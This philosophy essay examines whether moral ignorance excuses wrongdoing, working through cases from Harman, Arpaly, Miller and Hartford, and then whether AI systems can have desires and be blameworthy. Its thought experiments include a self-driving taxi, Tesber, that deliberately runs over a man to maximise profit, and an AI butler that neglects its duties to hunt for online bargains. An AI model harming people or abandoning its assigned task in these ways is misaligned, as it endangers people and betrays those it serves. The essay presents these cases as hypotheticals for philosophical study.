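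Arpaly thinks Huck's belief may be only a mistake, and that a merely cognitive shortcoming never makes anyone a morally worse person. A false belief reflects badly on someone only if it has the wrong sort of origin. Arpaly's test, in *On Being "Blameless Among One's Contemporaries"*, is whether the person would still have held the belief if they had cared about the right things. One man said he didn't believe that catcalls upset women, because no study showed it. He fails the test, since anyone concerned about women's wellbeing would have noticed without a study. Solomon, a boy in a remote farming community, believes that women are worse at abstract thinking, but he has never read a book by a woman or discussed science with one. He passes, at least until he goes to a university and meets women who are professors.

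These two beliefs are about facts, but Arpaly thinks moral beliefs can be honest mistakes too, so she can't argue for No Excuse the way Harman does. If someone who cared about the right things could still hold a false moral belief, holding it doesn't prove that she cares too little. For Arpaly, acting on the belief is the evidence that she does. Deirdre, who cares about people rather than about morality as such, refuses to do what the clever teacher has convinced her is right. Someone who goes along with the teacher apparently lacks the concern that stopped Deirdre.

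Hartford (2019), in *Moral and Factual Ignorance*, gives a good reason to side with Arpaly about belief. The daughters of the 1950s father who saved only for his sons' education may well have agreed with him, and even scoffed at women who wanted to go to college. If holding the belief is itself a lack of care, the daughters care too little about themselves. Hartford finds this far too blunt, because they had every motive to reject the belief and absorbed it from the people around them. If the belief doesn't show a lack of care in the daughters, it doesn't show one in their father just by being false. Hartford suggests that even he may be "more ignorant than vicious". Arpaly could still blame him for acting on the belief.

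### Cleo's sympathy

Wieland (2017), an earlier critic, had already used the label "no excuse". His *What's Special about Moral Ignorance?* challenges two claims that he finds in Harman's work: that moral ignorance always implies a lack of good will, and that the moral truth is always accessible. Harman has since written that her view doesn't depend on accessibility, so the claim about good will matters more.

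Wieland's main example, which Miller quotes, is Cleo, who keeps two slaves and makes them work without pay. She has tried seriously to find out whether slavery is wrong, and she knows all the relevant facts, including how the slaves suffer and that with worse luck she could have been a slave herself. She doesn't want them to suffer, and she sympathizes with them. But because of her limited social surroundings, she concludes that slavery is permissible. Wieland infers that Cleo cares about her slaves' suffering and therefore doesn't act from a bad will.

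He anticipates the objection that Cleo doesn't care *enough*, because if she did, she would treat her slaves acceptably. He replies that this demands too much, since people must sometimes be able to do wrong with good will.

Miller agrees that someone can care enough about a person and still misjudge harming them, but he doesn't think Cleo is an example. He thinks it is easy to care a little, and her sympathy may be no greater than what people feel for a caged animal. He compares her to a mother who meets her son's basic needs as long as they don't get in the way of what she wants. She would buy herself new shoes rather than pay for the boy's annual check-up, and think it the more sensible use of the money. She cares about her son, but clearly not enough. To refute No Excuse, Miller needs someone who cares as much as morality demands and still does wrong because of a false moral belief.

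### Clark tells the truth

Miller's own example is Clark, who works on the production line of a bottling plant. One of his machines malfunctions through no fault of his, and he promptly fixes it. Nobody will find out unless he reports it. The manager requires such reports but is bad-tempered and will probably punish Clark by cutting his overtime. Clark's two children have toothaches, and without the overtime he and his wife can't afford the dentist.

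Clark loves his children and can hardly bear the thought of harming them. But he believes that people must always volunteer the truth, however severe the consequences, and that doing right sometimes requires sacrifice. He tells his manager the truth, the manager cuts his overtime, and the children go without treatment.

Miller thinks Clark acted wrongly. Keeping quiet would have been a small deception with negligible effects, and Clark has a special obligation to look after his children. (Readers who aren't convinced can suppose the money was for heating in winter.) But Miller stipulates that Clark has reflected on his moral beliefs, discussed them with people who disagree, and stayed open to the possibility that he is wrong, so he isn't careless or arrogant about them.

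According to Miller, Clark's mistake is to care too much about honesty, not too little about his children. Step 2 of the argument for No Excuse fails here. Clark believes that his children's pain counts heavily against telling the manager, but he doesn't conclude that telling is wrong, since that conclusion also depends on how much he thinks honesty counts in favour of telling. Similarly, a jury may give one witness all the credence she deserves and still reach the wrong verdict because it believed another witness too readily.

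Miller explains the error by distinguishing two senses of "caring enough". One is caring enough to be led to the right conclusion, and the other is caring as much as morality demands. He thinks Harman assumes that anyone who cares as much as morality demands will also care enough to see that the act is wrong. Miller's counterexample is Clark, who cares about his children as much as he should but isn't led to the right conclusion.

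Harman could try to excuse Clark and still keep No Excuse. She already allows other excuses, such as severe depression, for people who happen to have false moral beliefs. She might say that Clark's care for his children, rather than his ignorance, excuses him. But Clark would have kept quiet if he had known that telling was wrong, so his ignorance explains how such a devoted father could do this to his children. Anne's ignorance about the cyanide excuses her in the same way. Hartford makes the general point that on a quality-of-will account, moral or factual ignorance excuses when it breaks the link between a wrong act and insufficient concern. If Clark cares enough, then, Harman has no good reason to treat him differently from Anne, so she has to argue that he doesn't care enough.

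### How much is enough?

Miller compares Clark with Mark, who faces the same choice. Mark loves his children at least as much as anyone does, but he cares less about truth-telling than Clark does, so he correctly decides to keep quiet. Miller stipulates that Clark cares about his children exactly as Mark does. If Mark cares enough about them, it seems Clark must too.

This follows only if "enough" refers to an amount of care we can measure without looking at what else the person cares about. A defender of No Excuse can instead say that caring enough about something means caring about it more than about any less important thing that competes with it. Clark would then fail to care enough about his children simply because he puts honesty above them.

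Miller replies with the case of Kairah, who spends much of her spare time and money helping the poor. She is also devoted to her friends and loves to surprise them with presents. On her way into a shop, she notices a starving person, but she spends the last of her pay on an amusing knick-knack for a friend instead of buying the starving person a meal. Miller thinks Kairah cares too much about amusing her friends, not too little about the poor. He argues that she already does far more for the poor than ordinary people do, and that if she cared about them even more, she would make other bad decisions, such as giving away money her own family needs.

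The comparison with ordinary people is weak evidence, because ordinary people may care too little about the poor. Arpaly notes a similar problem with everyday judgments of character, which often compare a person with others who might have been in the same position. A father who does much less of the tedious childcare than his wife can still look good because he does more than other fathers, even though he looks bad compared with parents in general. Kairah may also care about the poor in general but be rather cold towards the hungry person at the door. Miller's other reason is better, as an example with invented numbers shows.

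Suppose the children's interests deserve a weight of 10 and truth-telling deserves 4. Clark gives the children 10 and truth-telling 12. A careless parent gives the children 3 and truth-telling 4. Both tell the manager the truth, because both give more weight to truth-telling than to the children, and the children suffer equally. Someone who saw only this decision couldn't tell the two parents apart. Nor could they tell from a single decision whether a trained AI system gave one consideration too much weight or another too little.

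Now suppose that the children's interests conflict with a convenience worth 5 to each parent, such as a free Saturday. Clark gives up his Saturday because his children's interests are worth 10 to him, but the careless parent, to whom they are worth only 3, keeps his. The careless parent's children lose out to almost anything, while Clark's lose out when honesty is at stake.

The careless parent would decide correctly both times if he raised the weight he gives his children from 3 to 10. Clark could correct his decision about the manager by raising the weight he gives his children from 10 to 13, but then he would put their toothaches above something that deserves 11, perhaps protecting a workmate from a serious injury. He would do better to give less weight to truth-telling. Miller makes this point about Kairah, and it is a good reason to say that Clark's error concerns honesty rather than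 his children.

### Wanting and judging

So far, "care" has covered two attitudes, and a person can have one without the other. Miller distinguishes conative care, which is wanting something protected, from doxastic care, which is judging that it counts as a reason. In one of his examples, Candace tells an insensitive joke that hurts Dante's feelings. She may show a lack of good will because she has little desire to spare his feelings, or because she doesn't see hurting them as a reason not to tell the joke.

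This distinction matters if we reverse Huck's story. Suppose he is just as torn as in the novel, but follows his conscience and hands Jim over. If his concern for Jim was enough to earn him praise for doing right, it is puzzling that the same concern doesn't excuse him for doing wrong. Miller suggests an answer on Harman's behalf. In the original story, Huck acts from his conative care for Jim. In the reversed story, he acts on his belief that Jim's interests matter less than a white person's, and this belief is a lack of doxastic care.

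In *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, Rudy-Hiller also blames the reversed Huck, but doesn't need to trace his act to anything he cares about. A person can follow a norm out of habit or social pressure, without caring about what it protects. Someone who has kept kosher since childhood may realize that the rules mean nothing to her. Huck may likewise be in the grip of a norm about returning slaves. If he acts on it, though, he treats it as a good enough reason to disregard another person, and Rudy-Hiller thinks doing this even once can show an objectionable quality of will.

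Arpaly's Immanuel is harder to blame. He has concluded that he must never lie, even to save a life. When a would-be murderer asks where Gotlieb is, Immanuel is tormented but lies, and then feels guilty relief. Arpaly praises him for the lie and says he cares about human life at least as much as the rest of us do. Miller reverses this story too, so that Immanuel is equally tormented but tells the murderer the truth. Unlike Huck, he doesn't believe that his victim matters less than other people. He may think that a life matters enormously but that the duty not to lie always comes first. Miller concludes that Immanuel may lack neither conative nor doxastic care, even though saving a life is clearly more important than avoiding a lie.

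Miller calls this the Sufficient Care Excuse, and it doesn't cover every sincere follower of a false moral theory. Suppose that keeping promises matters in itself. A utilitarian thinks it matters only when it makes people happier or gives them more of what they want. He may hate to break his word, and so have plenty of conative care for promises. But when he breaks a promise he ought to have kept, his act reflects the judgment that promises don't matter in themselves. Miller thinks this is a lack of doxastic care, so the excuse doesn't apply. A Kantian can avoid this lack of care if his theory says that other people's welfare is important but that some duties always override it.

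This has the uncomfortable result that the utilitarian who skips a promised visit to his aunt to help at a food bank may have no excuse, while Immanuel may have one for sending a murderer to Gotlieb. The utilitarian's wrong is much smaller, so he would deserve little blame. Still, it is strange that Immanuel may escape blame for giving up a life because lives are important in his theory, when under that theory their importance never affects whether he lies.

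### Too much concern for money

Miller sees that his argument might excuse too many people. A slave-owner, for example, could care very much about her slaves but even more about her finances. If caring too much about honesty makes Clark innocent, then perhaps caring too much about money makes her innocent too.

Miller considers two limits that would rule her out, though he doesn't commit himself to them. The person must have overvalued a genuine moral consideration, and that consideration must not be vastly less important than the one it displaced. Honesty passes, since Miller thinks the children's dental treatment outweighs it only moderately. The slave-owner's finances fail, because no financial consideration comes close in importance to a person's freedom. The Mafia killer's loyalty to his family may be a genuine consideration, but it is vastly less important than the shop owner's life.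 The limits also threaten Immanuel's excuse, and Miller acknowledges that some readers will think so. If utilitarianism is true, honesty doesn't matter in itself, so even Clark might fail the first limit.

Miller wants a better reason for these limits than that they give the verdicts he likes. He suggests that for some things, caring enough includes putting them first. Someone who would trade another person's freedom for a better income doesn't care enough about that freedom.

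The best reply for No Excuse starts from this concession. If caring enough about a slave's freedom includes putting it above money, perhaps caring enough about a child in pain includes putting her above a harmless silence at work. The order or proportions of a person's concerns would then matter, rather than the amount of each. Arpaly describes Deirdre as caring about the relevant things "in the right order" and says that the right *mix* of concerns excuses a wrong act. Harman likewise says that inadequate caring can consist in having a certain set of attitudes, and need not be the absence of one.

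If we count only the children and truth-telling, the children deserve 10 out of 14, or about 71 per cent, of a parent's concern. Clark gives them 10 out of 22, or 45 per cent, and the careless parent gives them 3 out of 7, or 43 per cent. By this measure, the two parents look almost equally bad. A defender of No Excuse can accept this and say that Clark is a much better father, as the free Saturday shows, but that we are blaming him for one act, in which he ranked his children's pain below something that mattered less. His daughter could fairly complain that he let her tooth hurt so that his manager would hear about a machine that was already working again.

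The complaint has force, but the reply creates a problem. People who know all the facts and still misjudge an act have very often ranked its pros and cons wrongly. If every such error counts as caring too little, then "she cared too little" means hardly more than "she weighed it wrongly", and it can't explain why weighing it wrongly is blameworthy, which is what Harman and Arpaly wanted care to explain. Arpaly would also find it hard to keep her claim that a merely cognitive shortcoming makes nobody worse, since misjudging how much honesty counts may be such a shortcoming.

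Arpaly can also answer Miller by asking what moved Clark to speak. Miller says that Clark is strongly committed to truth-telling, but also that he believes silence would be wrong and that doing right involves sacrifice. If Clark cares about honesty for its own sake, or about being straight with his manager, he gives too much weight to something that matters, and Miller's defence of him is persuasive. But he may have told the truth only because he wanted to do the right thing, whatever that was. The 12 would then measure his de dicto concern, and he would have reported his workmates' union meetings just as readily if he had believed that morality required it. On Arpaly's account, a wish to do right as such is not concern for anything that makes acts right, so it would fail the first of Miller's own limits, just as the slave-owner's concern for money does.

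## Can an AI system care about anything in the sense that blame requires?

Clark and the careless parent both leave their children with toothache, but they differ in how much they care. No one doubts that both are able to care. A machine that hurts someone might be indifferent to that person in the way a callous human is, or it might be like a thermostat, which cannot care about anything.

Altehenger and colleagues argue that some machines are more like the callous person. They accept Arpaly and Schroeder's formula, which makes blame depend on the intrinsic desires an agent has or lacks, and ask whether a machine can meet its conditions.

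### Travis and Tesber

Travis drives a taxi and cares only about profit. He has learned that he earns most by driving fast, and that obeying the traffic rules usually pays, except when nobody is watching. One night he is taking some customers down a long, narrow lane when he sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive around the man, and stopping or turning back would take a lot of time. Travis runs the man over, since it is dark, the customers are deep in conversation, and nobody will ever find out.

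Tesber is a self-driving taxi in the same lane. Like Travis, its main goal is to maximize profit, and it has learned the same things about rules and witnesses. It detects the man, infers that running him over is the most efficient way to achieve its goal, and does so. Altehenger and colleagues assume that Travis is blameworthy because his indifference to moral considerations is a lack of good will. Anyone who wants to excuse Tesber must then find a difference between the two. The obvious suggestion is that Tesber, unlike Travis, is indifferent only in a metaphorical sense.

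Tesber, as described, has no opinion about whether it may kill people. This makes it different from the slaveholder and from the hospital's bed manager, which classified a painful discharge as permissible. The difference doesn't matter on the desire-based account, because blame depends on what an agent wants rather than what it judges. Factual mistakes still matter, though. If Tesber's cameras had led it to mistake the man for a heap of old clothes, it would be in the same position as Anne with the cyanide.

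Other philosophers understand caring differently. David Shoemaker identifies it with a disposition to have certain emotions, and Talbert bases quality of will on a person's judgments. Altehenger and colleagues set these accounts aside because they don't want to claim that machines have emotions or make normative judgments. This makes their task easier, but someone who thinks, as Harman does, that moral belief is a way of caring would need a separate argument about whether machines have moral beliefs.

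### Four theories of desire

Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber has desires on three of the four theories of desire they consider, and might have them on the fourth. They attribute a mind to it only in a minimal sense that doesn't require consciousness, emotions or speech.

On the standard functionalist theory, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. Tesber tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to make money, and this tendency doesn't depend on any deeper one, so it wants profit intrinsically. A critic might say that Tesber's representations aren't beliefs, perhaps because beliefs must help to produce what a creature says. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this requirement would also deny desires to infants, most animals and people who have lost much of their language to severe aphasia. They think that any theory on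 which these creatures have desires will imply that Tesber, or at least some similar systems, have them too.

That seems too quick. A hungry dog begs, digs, raids the bin and waits by the door, and a theory could require this kind of versatility without requiring speech. Tesber meets such a requirement only because the story has it draw conclusions about witnesses, which an actual car may or may not do.

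Teleofunctionalists say that a desire is a state whose proper function is to cause certain behaviour, much as a heart's function is to pump blood. In animals, such functions come from evolution or learning. Machines have no evolutionary history, but they can learn, and designers can give their parts functions. Altehenger and colleagues point out that if design couldn't give parts functions, even an android that behaved and processed information exactly as we do would have no desires.

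The phenomenological theory is the least favourable to Tesber. It holds that to desire something is to be disposed to have certain feelings, such as pleasure when you come to believe you have got it. Altehenger and colleagues reply that nobody yet knows which physical or functional properties give rise to feelings, so we can't rule out that a machine has feelings. But this gives us no reason to think that Tesber feels anything.

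The remaining theory matters most here because Arpaly and Schroeder themselves hold it. According to the reward theory, intrinsic desires are states of a learning system. Altehenger and colleagues explain it with Louis, who is dancing with Ella:

1. Ella moves her left foot forward. Louis sees this and moves his right foot back.
2. That is the correct step, so Ella smiles at him.
3. Louis's brain represents the smile. Because of how his learning system works, this representation directly makes it more likely that the system will release a positive learning signal, as long as the smile was at least slightly unexpected.
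4. The signal strengthens the connection between seeing her left foot move and moving his right foot.
5. The next time Ella makes that move, Louis is more likely to respond in the same way, and if all goes well she smiles again.

The desire lies in step 3. Louis intrinsically wants people to smile at him because his learning system treats smiles as a reward. The pleasure he feels and the dance step he learns are effects of the desire.

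Many machines learn in roughly this way. Altehenger and colleagues describe a computer-game character whose designers want it to maximize a human player's enjoyment. The player gives feedback on its actions, and positive feedback makes the character more likely to act similarly in future. On the reward theory, the character intrinsically wants positive feedback. Likewise, if Tesber's learning system treats profit as a reward, Tesber intrinsically wants profit.

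The game character wants the player's approval, whereas its designers meant it to want the player to enjoy the game. A player who gave good marks only out of politeness would satisfy its desire just as well as one who enjoyed playing. So even if the reward theory shows that a machine can want something, it doesn't show that the machine wants anything for a person's sake.

### Explaining an act by a missing desire

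On this account, Tesber is blameworthy because of the desires it lacks. Whichever moral theory is true, it has no desire for the complete right or for the relevant part of it, which is to avoid killing people. Its desire for profit doesn't make it blameworthy, since there is nothing wrong with wanting money.

But an agent always lacks countless desires when it acts, and most of them are irrelevant. A missing desire matters only if its absence explains the act. Arpaly and Schroeder illustrate this with a failed harvest. We can say that the crops failed because the rains didn't come. It would be silly to say that they failed because aliens didn't bring eternal life to every creature on Earth, even though the crops would have survived if they had.

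Arpaly and Schroeder's explanation uses possible worlds, which are ways things could have gone. A world is nearby if little would have had to be different. The rains come and the crops survive in some nearby worlds, but the aliens don't arrive in any. They therefore require that a missing cause be present in some nearby worlds and make a difference there.

Altehenger and colleagues say that Tesber meets this condition. Its designers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people, or it could have acquired one by learning in the right environment. If the desire had been strong enough, Tesber would have stopped for the man. But a dog or a toddler could not easily have had such a sophisticated desire, because its biology doesn't allow it. When a toddler hits his brother with a toy truck, the absence of that desire doesn't explain the blow, so he isn't blameworthy under the formula.

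On this account, a machine can also deserve credit. A healthcare robot would show good will, at least in part, if it relieved a patient's suffering because it intrinsically wanted to. A combat drone whose only desire is to kill people, whoever they are, would show ill will.

Many people will find it absurd to blame a taxi. Altehenger and colleagues reply that if it is absurd, their argument still shows that either Arpaly and Schroeder's account of blame or some very influential theories of desire must be false.

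### Whose possibility is it?

The argument relies on what the designers could have done, so the nearby world might show something about them rather than about Tesber. Many harmful objects could easily have been harmless. If a paper shredder injures a child, the fact that it could have had a guard over the blades is a reason to blame the manufacturer, not the shredder. Altehenger and colleagues don't discuss this worry.

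They could reply that a shredder wants nothing, with or without a guard, whereas Tesber has desires and could have had better ones. That is a fair reply, but then Tesber's desires already distinguish it from the shredder. The nearby world is needed only to distinguish Tesber from the dog, and it isn't clear that it can do so. Suppose geneticists found a cheap way to breed dogs that cared about human life. There would then be nearby worlds in which the dog next door has that desire and doesn't bite the postman. It is hard to believe that the actual dog, which nobody has altered, would become blameworthy just because people had learned to breed dogs differently.

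The condition may also excuse people whom Altehenger and colleagues want to blame. Suppose Travis is a psychopath whose biology makes concern for others as remote a possibility for him as for a dog. Then the absence of concern doesn't explain why he ran the man over, and he isn't to blame for lacking it. Yet when they consider whether Travis might be a psychopath, they reply that many prominent theorists think psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. This reply is hard to reconcile with their reason for excusing the dog.

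On the reward theory, what Tesber intrinsically wants depends on what its learning system treats as a reward. If that is always profit, a different environment, such as a city with more police, could only teach the taxi to stop for people as a means to profit. Learning to care through its own experience might seem to reveal more about Tesber than being redesigned to care, but for the taxi to want people's safety for its own sake, someone would probably have to change the reward.

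Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI systems can pursue goals autonomously but can't be morally responsible, because they rely on human goals and values that people have built into their design.

Dependence alone doesn't seem to be enough for this conclusion. Perhaps Travis would have cared about other people only if someone had brought him up differently, but we still call him ruthless. A missing desire can explain what an agent did no matter whose fault its absence is. Altehenger and colleagues still need to show that the taxi in the nearby world is Tesber with a different desire, rather than a different taxi that the company could have built. This is plausible if the engineers would have had to change only one term in the reward, but much less plausible if they would have had to retrain the whole system from scratch.

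### When the reward comes from outside

Unlike Tesber, most language models don't have their own learning mechanism, and Altehenger and colleagues don't discuss how the reward theory applies to such models. In one common kind of training, a separate program scores the model's answers. Another program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, to make high-scoring answers more likely. The weights usually stay fixed while people use the model.

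Louis's own representation of Ella's smile affects his learning signal, but the language model's training depends on the score, which the model may never represent. After its release, the model receives no learning signal. Taken literally, the reward theory seems to imply that the released model has no intrinsic desires.

A model with no intrinsic desires would not necessarily be as indifferent as Tesber. Arpaly and Schroeder say that a missing desire must explain an act by making it rational, and for them acting rationally is something like maximizing the expected satisfaction of one's intrinsic desires. Ignoring the man is rational for Tesber because he wants profit and doesn't want to avoid killing the man. Nothing is rational in this sense for a system with no intrinsic desires, so a missing desire can't explain what it does in this way, any more than it can explain what the shredder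 does.

If the scoring program counts as part of the system, any desires would belong to the whole training apparatus, and the model that answers a patient's questions is only one part of that. One could also drop the requirement that the system still be able to learn. If an injury stopped Louis from ever learning another dance step, he would surely still want Ella to smile at him. A defender of the reward theory can say that his brain still releases the signal, although it no longer has any effect. This explanation doesn't apply to a language model that has no such signal.

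A released language model might have desires on the functionalist and teleofunctionalist theories but lack them on the theory that Arpaly and Schroeder accept. The model has the disposition that functionalism requires if it reliably does whatever it represents as likely to spare patients pain, whether or not it is still learning. Its training may also have given its internal states the function that teleofunctionalism requires. Tesber's case doesn't reveal this disagreement between the theories because Tesber is still learning.

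### Concern as a trade-off between errors

In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King think a decision-maker's fairness depends on how much it cares about people in one group relative to people in another, rather than on how its decisions turn out for them. Different mistakes harm different people, and a decision-maker's attitudes to these mistakes determine how sure it must be before it acts. Unequal concern for two groups therefore shows up as different decision thresholds.

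The bed manager can illustrate this, with invented numbers. Suppose it estimates the probability *p* that a patient will be in severe pain if he goes home tonight. It can mistakenly keep a patient who would have been fine, which wastes a bed, or discharge one who will suffer. If it weights the wasted bed as 1 and the suffering as *c*, keeping him has an expected loss of 1 − *p* and discharging him has an expected loss of *c* × *p*. It therefore minimizes its expected loss by keeping him whenever *p* is above 1/(1 + *c*).

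Now suppose the system keeps surgical patients whenever *p* is above 0.2, but keeps psychiatric patients only when *p* is above 0.5. The first threshold means that *c* is 4, so the system counts a surgical patient's pain four times as much as a wasted bed. The second means that *c* is 1, so it counts a psychiatric patient's pain the same as a wasted bed. The psychiatric patients have a complaint even on a night when none of them suffers.

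This approach doesn't require a learning signal, so it can apply to a system that has stopped learning. It also helps distinguish Clark from the careless parent. If beds matter equally in both wards, the difference between the two thresholds must come from how much the patients count. But the comparison can't detect a system that is equally indifferent to everyone.

A threshold also doesn't show that a system has any concern to measure. A smoke alarm's sensitivity balances false alarms against missed fires. We can learn something about the manufacturer from that balance, but nobody thinks the alarm itself cares about the people it protects. As Altehenger and colleagues report, Babic and Johnson King hold that decision-making algorithms can themselves "have tendencies to regard certain things as having evaluative significance". They also think that people can fittingly resent an algorithm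 for caring too little about them. This is a stronger kind of blame than Altehenger and colleagues defend, and it applies to simpler machines. Babic and Johnson King don't base it on Arpaly and Schroeder's account, which they think doesn't fit the algorithms they discuss.

### Desires that somebody else installed

Some critics would deny that Tesber is responsible even if it had every mental capacity we have. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä grant for the sake of argument that engineers could build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values. They argue that the robots might still not be responsible, because of how they acquired these capacities.

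They borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her equally talented colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and values many things more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works just as hard and fully endorses her new way of life. Mele says Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, even though their minds are now alike in every relevant respect.

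For Mele, an attitude isn't authentically a person's own if she can't get rid of it and didn't arrange for that herself. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to machines that learn by reinforcement. Such a machine needs an objective, like a reward to maximize, or it would do nothing, not even learn. Other people choose the objective and the machine can't discard it, so everything it learns to do comes from an attitude that isn't authentically its own. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they use Mele's account again to argue that a robot's history would deprive it of the autonomy that responsibility requires.

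The obvious reply is that nobody chooses their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence matters, and that engineering a robot is more like brainwashing than like bringing up a child. But they also say that a compelled attitude doesn't have to come from an agent, which makes it hard to see why the desires we are born with and can't get rid of, such as the desire to avoid pain, don't count as compelled too. Another important difference is that the dean wronged Beth partly by destroying values she already had, while Tesber had no values before its designers gave it some.

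Altehenger and colleagues reply that philosophers who discuss manipulation usually ask whether someone could deserve harm for what manipulation made him do, whereas they themselves claim only that it can be correct to call Tesber ruthless. If neuroscientists had secretly made Travis ruthless, it might be unfair to punish him, but he would still be ruthless. This seems right about lasting traits, but it may be less convincing just after the manipulation, when Travis's friends would probably say that he wasn't himself.

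Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also compares design to covert manipulation, but he thinks designers' influence might be weak enough to leave a machine responsible if they specified its goals only in very abstract terms. Gudmunsen, in *Designing responsible agents*, makes the stronger claim that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. How hard it would be to design one depends on which theory we accept.

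### Reasons and feelings

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) object to autonomous weapons partly because they think moral judgment can't be reduced to rules that a computer could follow. They also argue that even a weapon that did the right thing would not be doing it for the right reasons. To take something as a reason, an agent must have a belief-like attitude about what counts in favour of acting, or at least find that some considerations stand out when it thinks about what to do. They hold that a machine can do neither, though not because it was designed. They compare sending such weapons to war with sending a sociopathic soldier, who might kill only legitimate targets but can't appreciate the moral reasons for sparing anyone else.

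The comparison with a sociopath doesn't do much to excuse Tesber. If a sociopathic soldier shot a bystander for being in his way, we would call him callous. Purves and colleagues could answer that the soldier acts for selfish reasons, whereas a machine acts for no reasons. But on the desire-based account, Tesber does act for a reason, since it wants profit and represents the quickest route as a way of getting it. So the disagreement depends on whether Tesber really wants anything.

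Their view also has a consequence that Altehenger and colleagues would have to resist. If no machine can act for moral reasons, there is no nearby world in which Tesber stops because it cares about the man. Tesber would then be in the same position as the dog, and the missing desire wouldn't explain what it did.

Other critics think the problem is that machines have no feelings. Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, and that without it they have no desires, agency or quality of will. Altehenger and colleagues reject this but say little about why. Semler (2025) replies more fully in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, with examples of a belief and a desire. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and packs her passport when she goes to Zurich, but having this belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker so that she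 can write on the whiteboard, and this desire needn't involve any feeling either.

Thea wants the marker only as a means to something else, but blame on Arpaly's account depends on intrinsic desires. Semler therefore traces Thea's desire to her wish to share what she knows, and says that this wish has no feeling of its own either. Fulfilling her ultimate desires might bring some feeling, but Thea doesn't have that feeling while she wants the marker. Semler also notes that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the desire.

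These examples show that a person can have a desire without feeling anything at the time. Arpaly would agree, since she thinks that someone can care about another person while asleep. But Thea is a conscious person, and a sleeper can wake up and be distressed by bad news. Someone who agrees with Véliz can say that an unfelt desire counts as a desire only because it can lead to feelings like these. Semler's examples don't rule out this view, which is essentially what the phenomenological theory says.

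### Is a language model choosing anything?

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) makes a different argument about language models. A thermometer reading of 22°C seems to be about the temperature only because we interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, not mistaken. Keshet calls this derived intentionality, which means that the reading is about the temperature for us but not for the thermometer. A person who believes there is a dog in the yard has intrinsic intentionality, because the thought means something to her.

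Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments and recognize its actions as its own, and that nothing can do this without intrinsic intentionality. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picks one partly at random. It may therefore give different answers if asked the same question twice, but Keshet says this variation isn't choice. In his view, models that write out their reasoning first are no different, because they produce the reasoning in the same way.

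Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but this doesn't settle much. A model can also run without randomness by always picking the most probable token, and we would still have to ask why that token was the most probable. If a callous person tossed a coin to decide which of two insults to use, the insult would still be his. Keshet also says that models learn to predict the next word in human text and don't generate their own answers during training, but this describes only the first stage. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they generate answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

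Keshet's claim about meaning is harder to answer. He draws on John Searle's argument that following rules for manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. Altehenger and colleagues mention it, but say only that they find such arguments controversial and unconvincing. Keshet also observes that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and then defend breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding. This observation doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. If a system gives a patient's pain great weight on one occasion and none on the next, for no reason to do with the patient, it is hard to credit the system with a lasting desire about his pain.

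In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that AI systems could in principle be moral agents, even without consciousness, but that existing ones are not. She holds that existing language models and reinforcement-learning systems lack mental states and so can't act intentionally. She also holds that they lack moral understanding and don't respond to moral reasons in the way that moral agency requires. She completed the thesis in January 2025, so her verdict on existing systems applies to the models of that time.

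Semler reaches this verdict under two kinds of theory. Representationalists think that having a mental state requires the right internal representations, while interpretivists think it is enough to behave in patterns that beliefs and desires make sense of. Altehenger and colleagues say that, on one interpretivist theory, many AI systems fairly obviously have desires, because attributing beliefs and desires to them reliably predicts what they do. They and Semler therefore disagree even about the theory under which machines most easily qualify.

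Semler also distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for them. Something could be the first kind of agent without being the second, which she thinks helps explain how responsibility gaps arise. She adds that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to systems that aren't moral agents, even when they reliably give the right answers, because this replaces a moral action with mere behaviour. On this view, the hospital was wrong to let the bed manager decide about the patient in pain, whatever it decided.

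### The point of blaming a machine

If Tesber is blameworthy in the attributability sense, we may call it ruthless and disapprove of what it did. But Altehenger and colleagues say that this doesn't justify punishing it or imply that it owes anyone an explanation. It also doesn't excuse the people who built or used Tesber, who may be blameworthy too. We would still need strong incentives to make such machines safe and a way to compensate the people they hurt.

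Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, consider why we should blame a taxi at all by asking what blame does for us. They reject retribution as a reason, because they see nothing good in making the guilty suffer and doubt that blame can harm near-future machines. But they think blame could improve a machine's behaviour if engineers or its own learning system used it as feedback. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* goes further and argues that military robots that can tell friend from foe should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it properly.

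Other uses of blame don't require the machine to understand it. People still condemn slaveholders who died long ago, and this helps them think about how to act now. If a robot waiter served white customers first, a diner who objected would show the customers served later that she was on their side. Blame can also change a relationship. Altehenger and Menges imagine an AI system that replaces a butler and starts to neglect the staff plan to hunt for bargains online. Its owners stop relying on it and order another.

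These are good reasons to say something when a machine causes harm, but they don't show that the machine is blameworthy. Altehenger and Menges accept this, and suggest that it might make sense to blame machines even if they are never blameworthy. The comparison with dead slaveholders is also weaker than it looks. They can't hear us, but we condemn them for having regarded other people as property. If the robot waiter has never regarded anyone in any way, the diner's complaint is about the restaurant or whoever trained the waiter.

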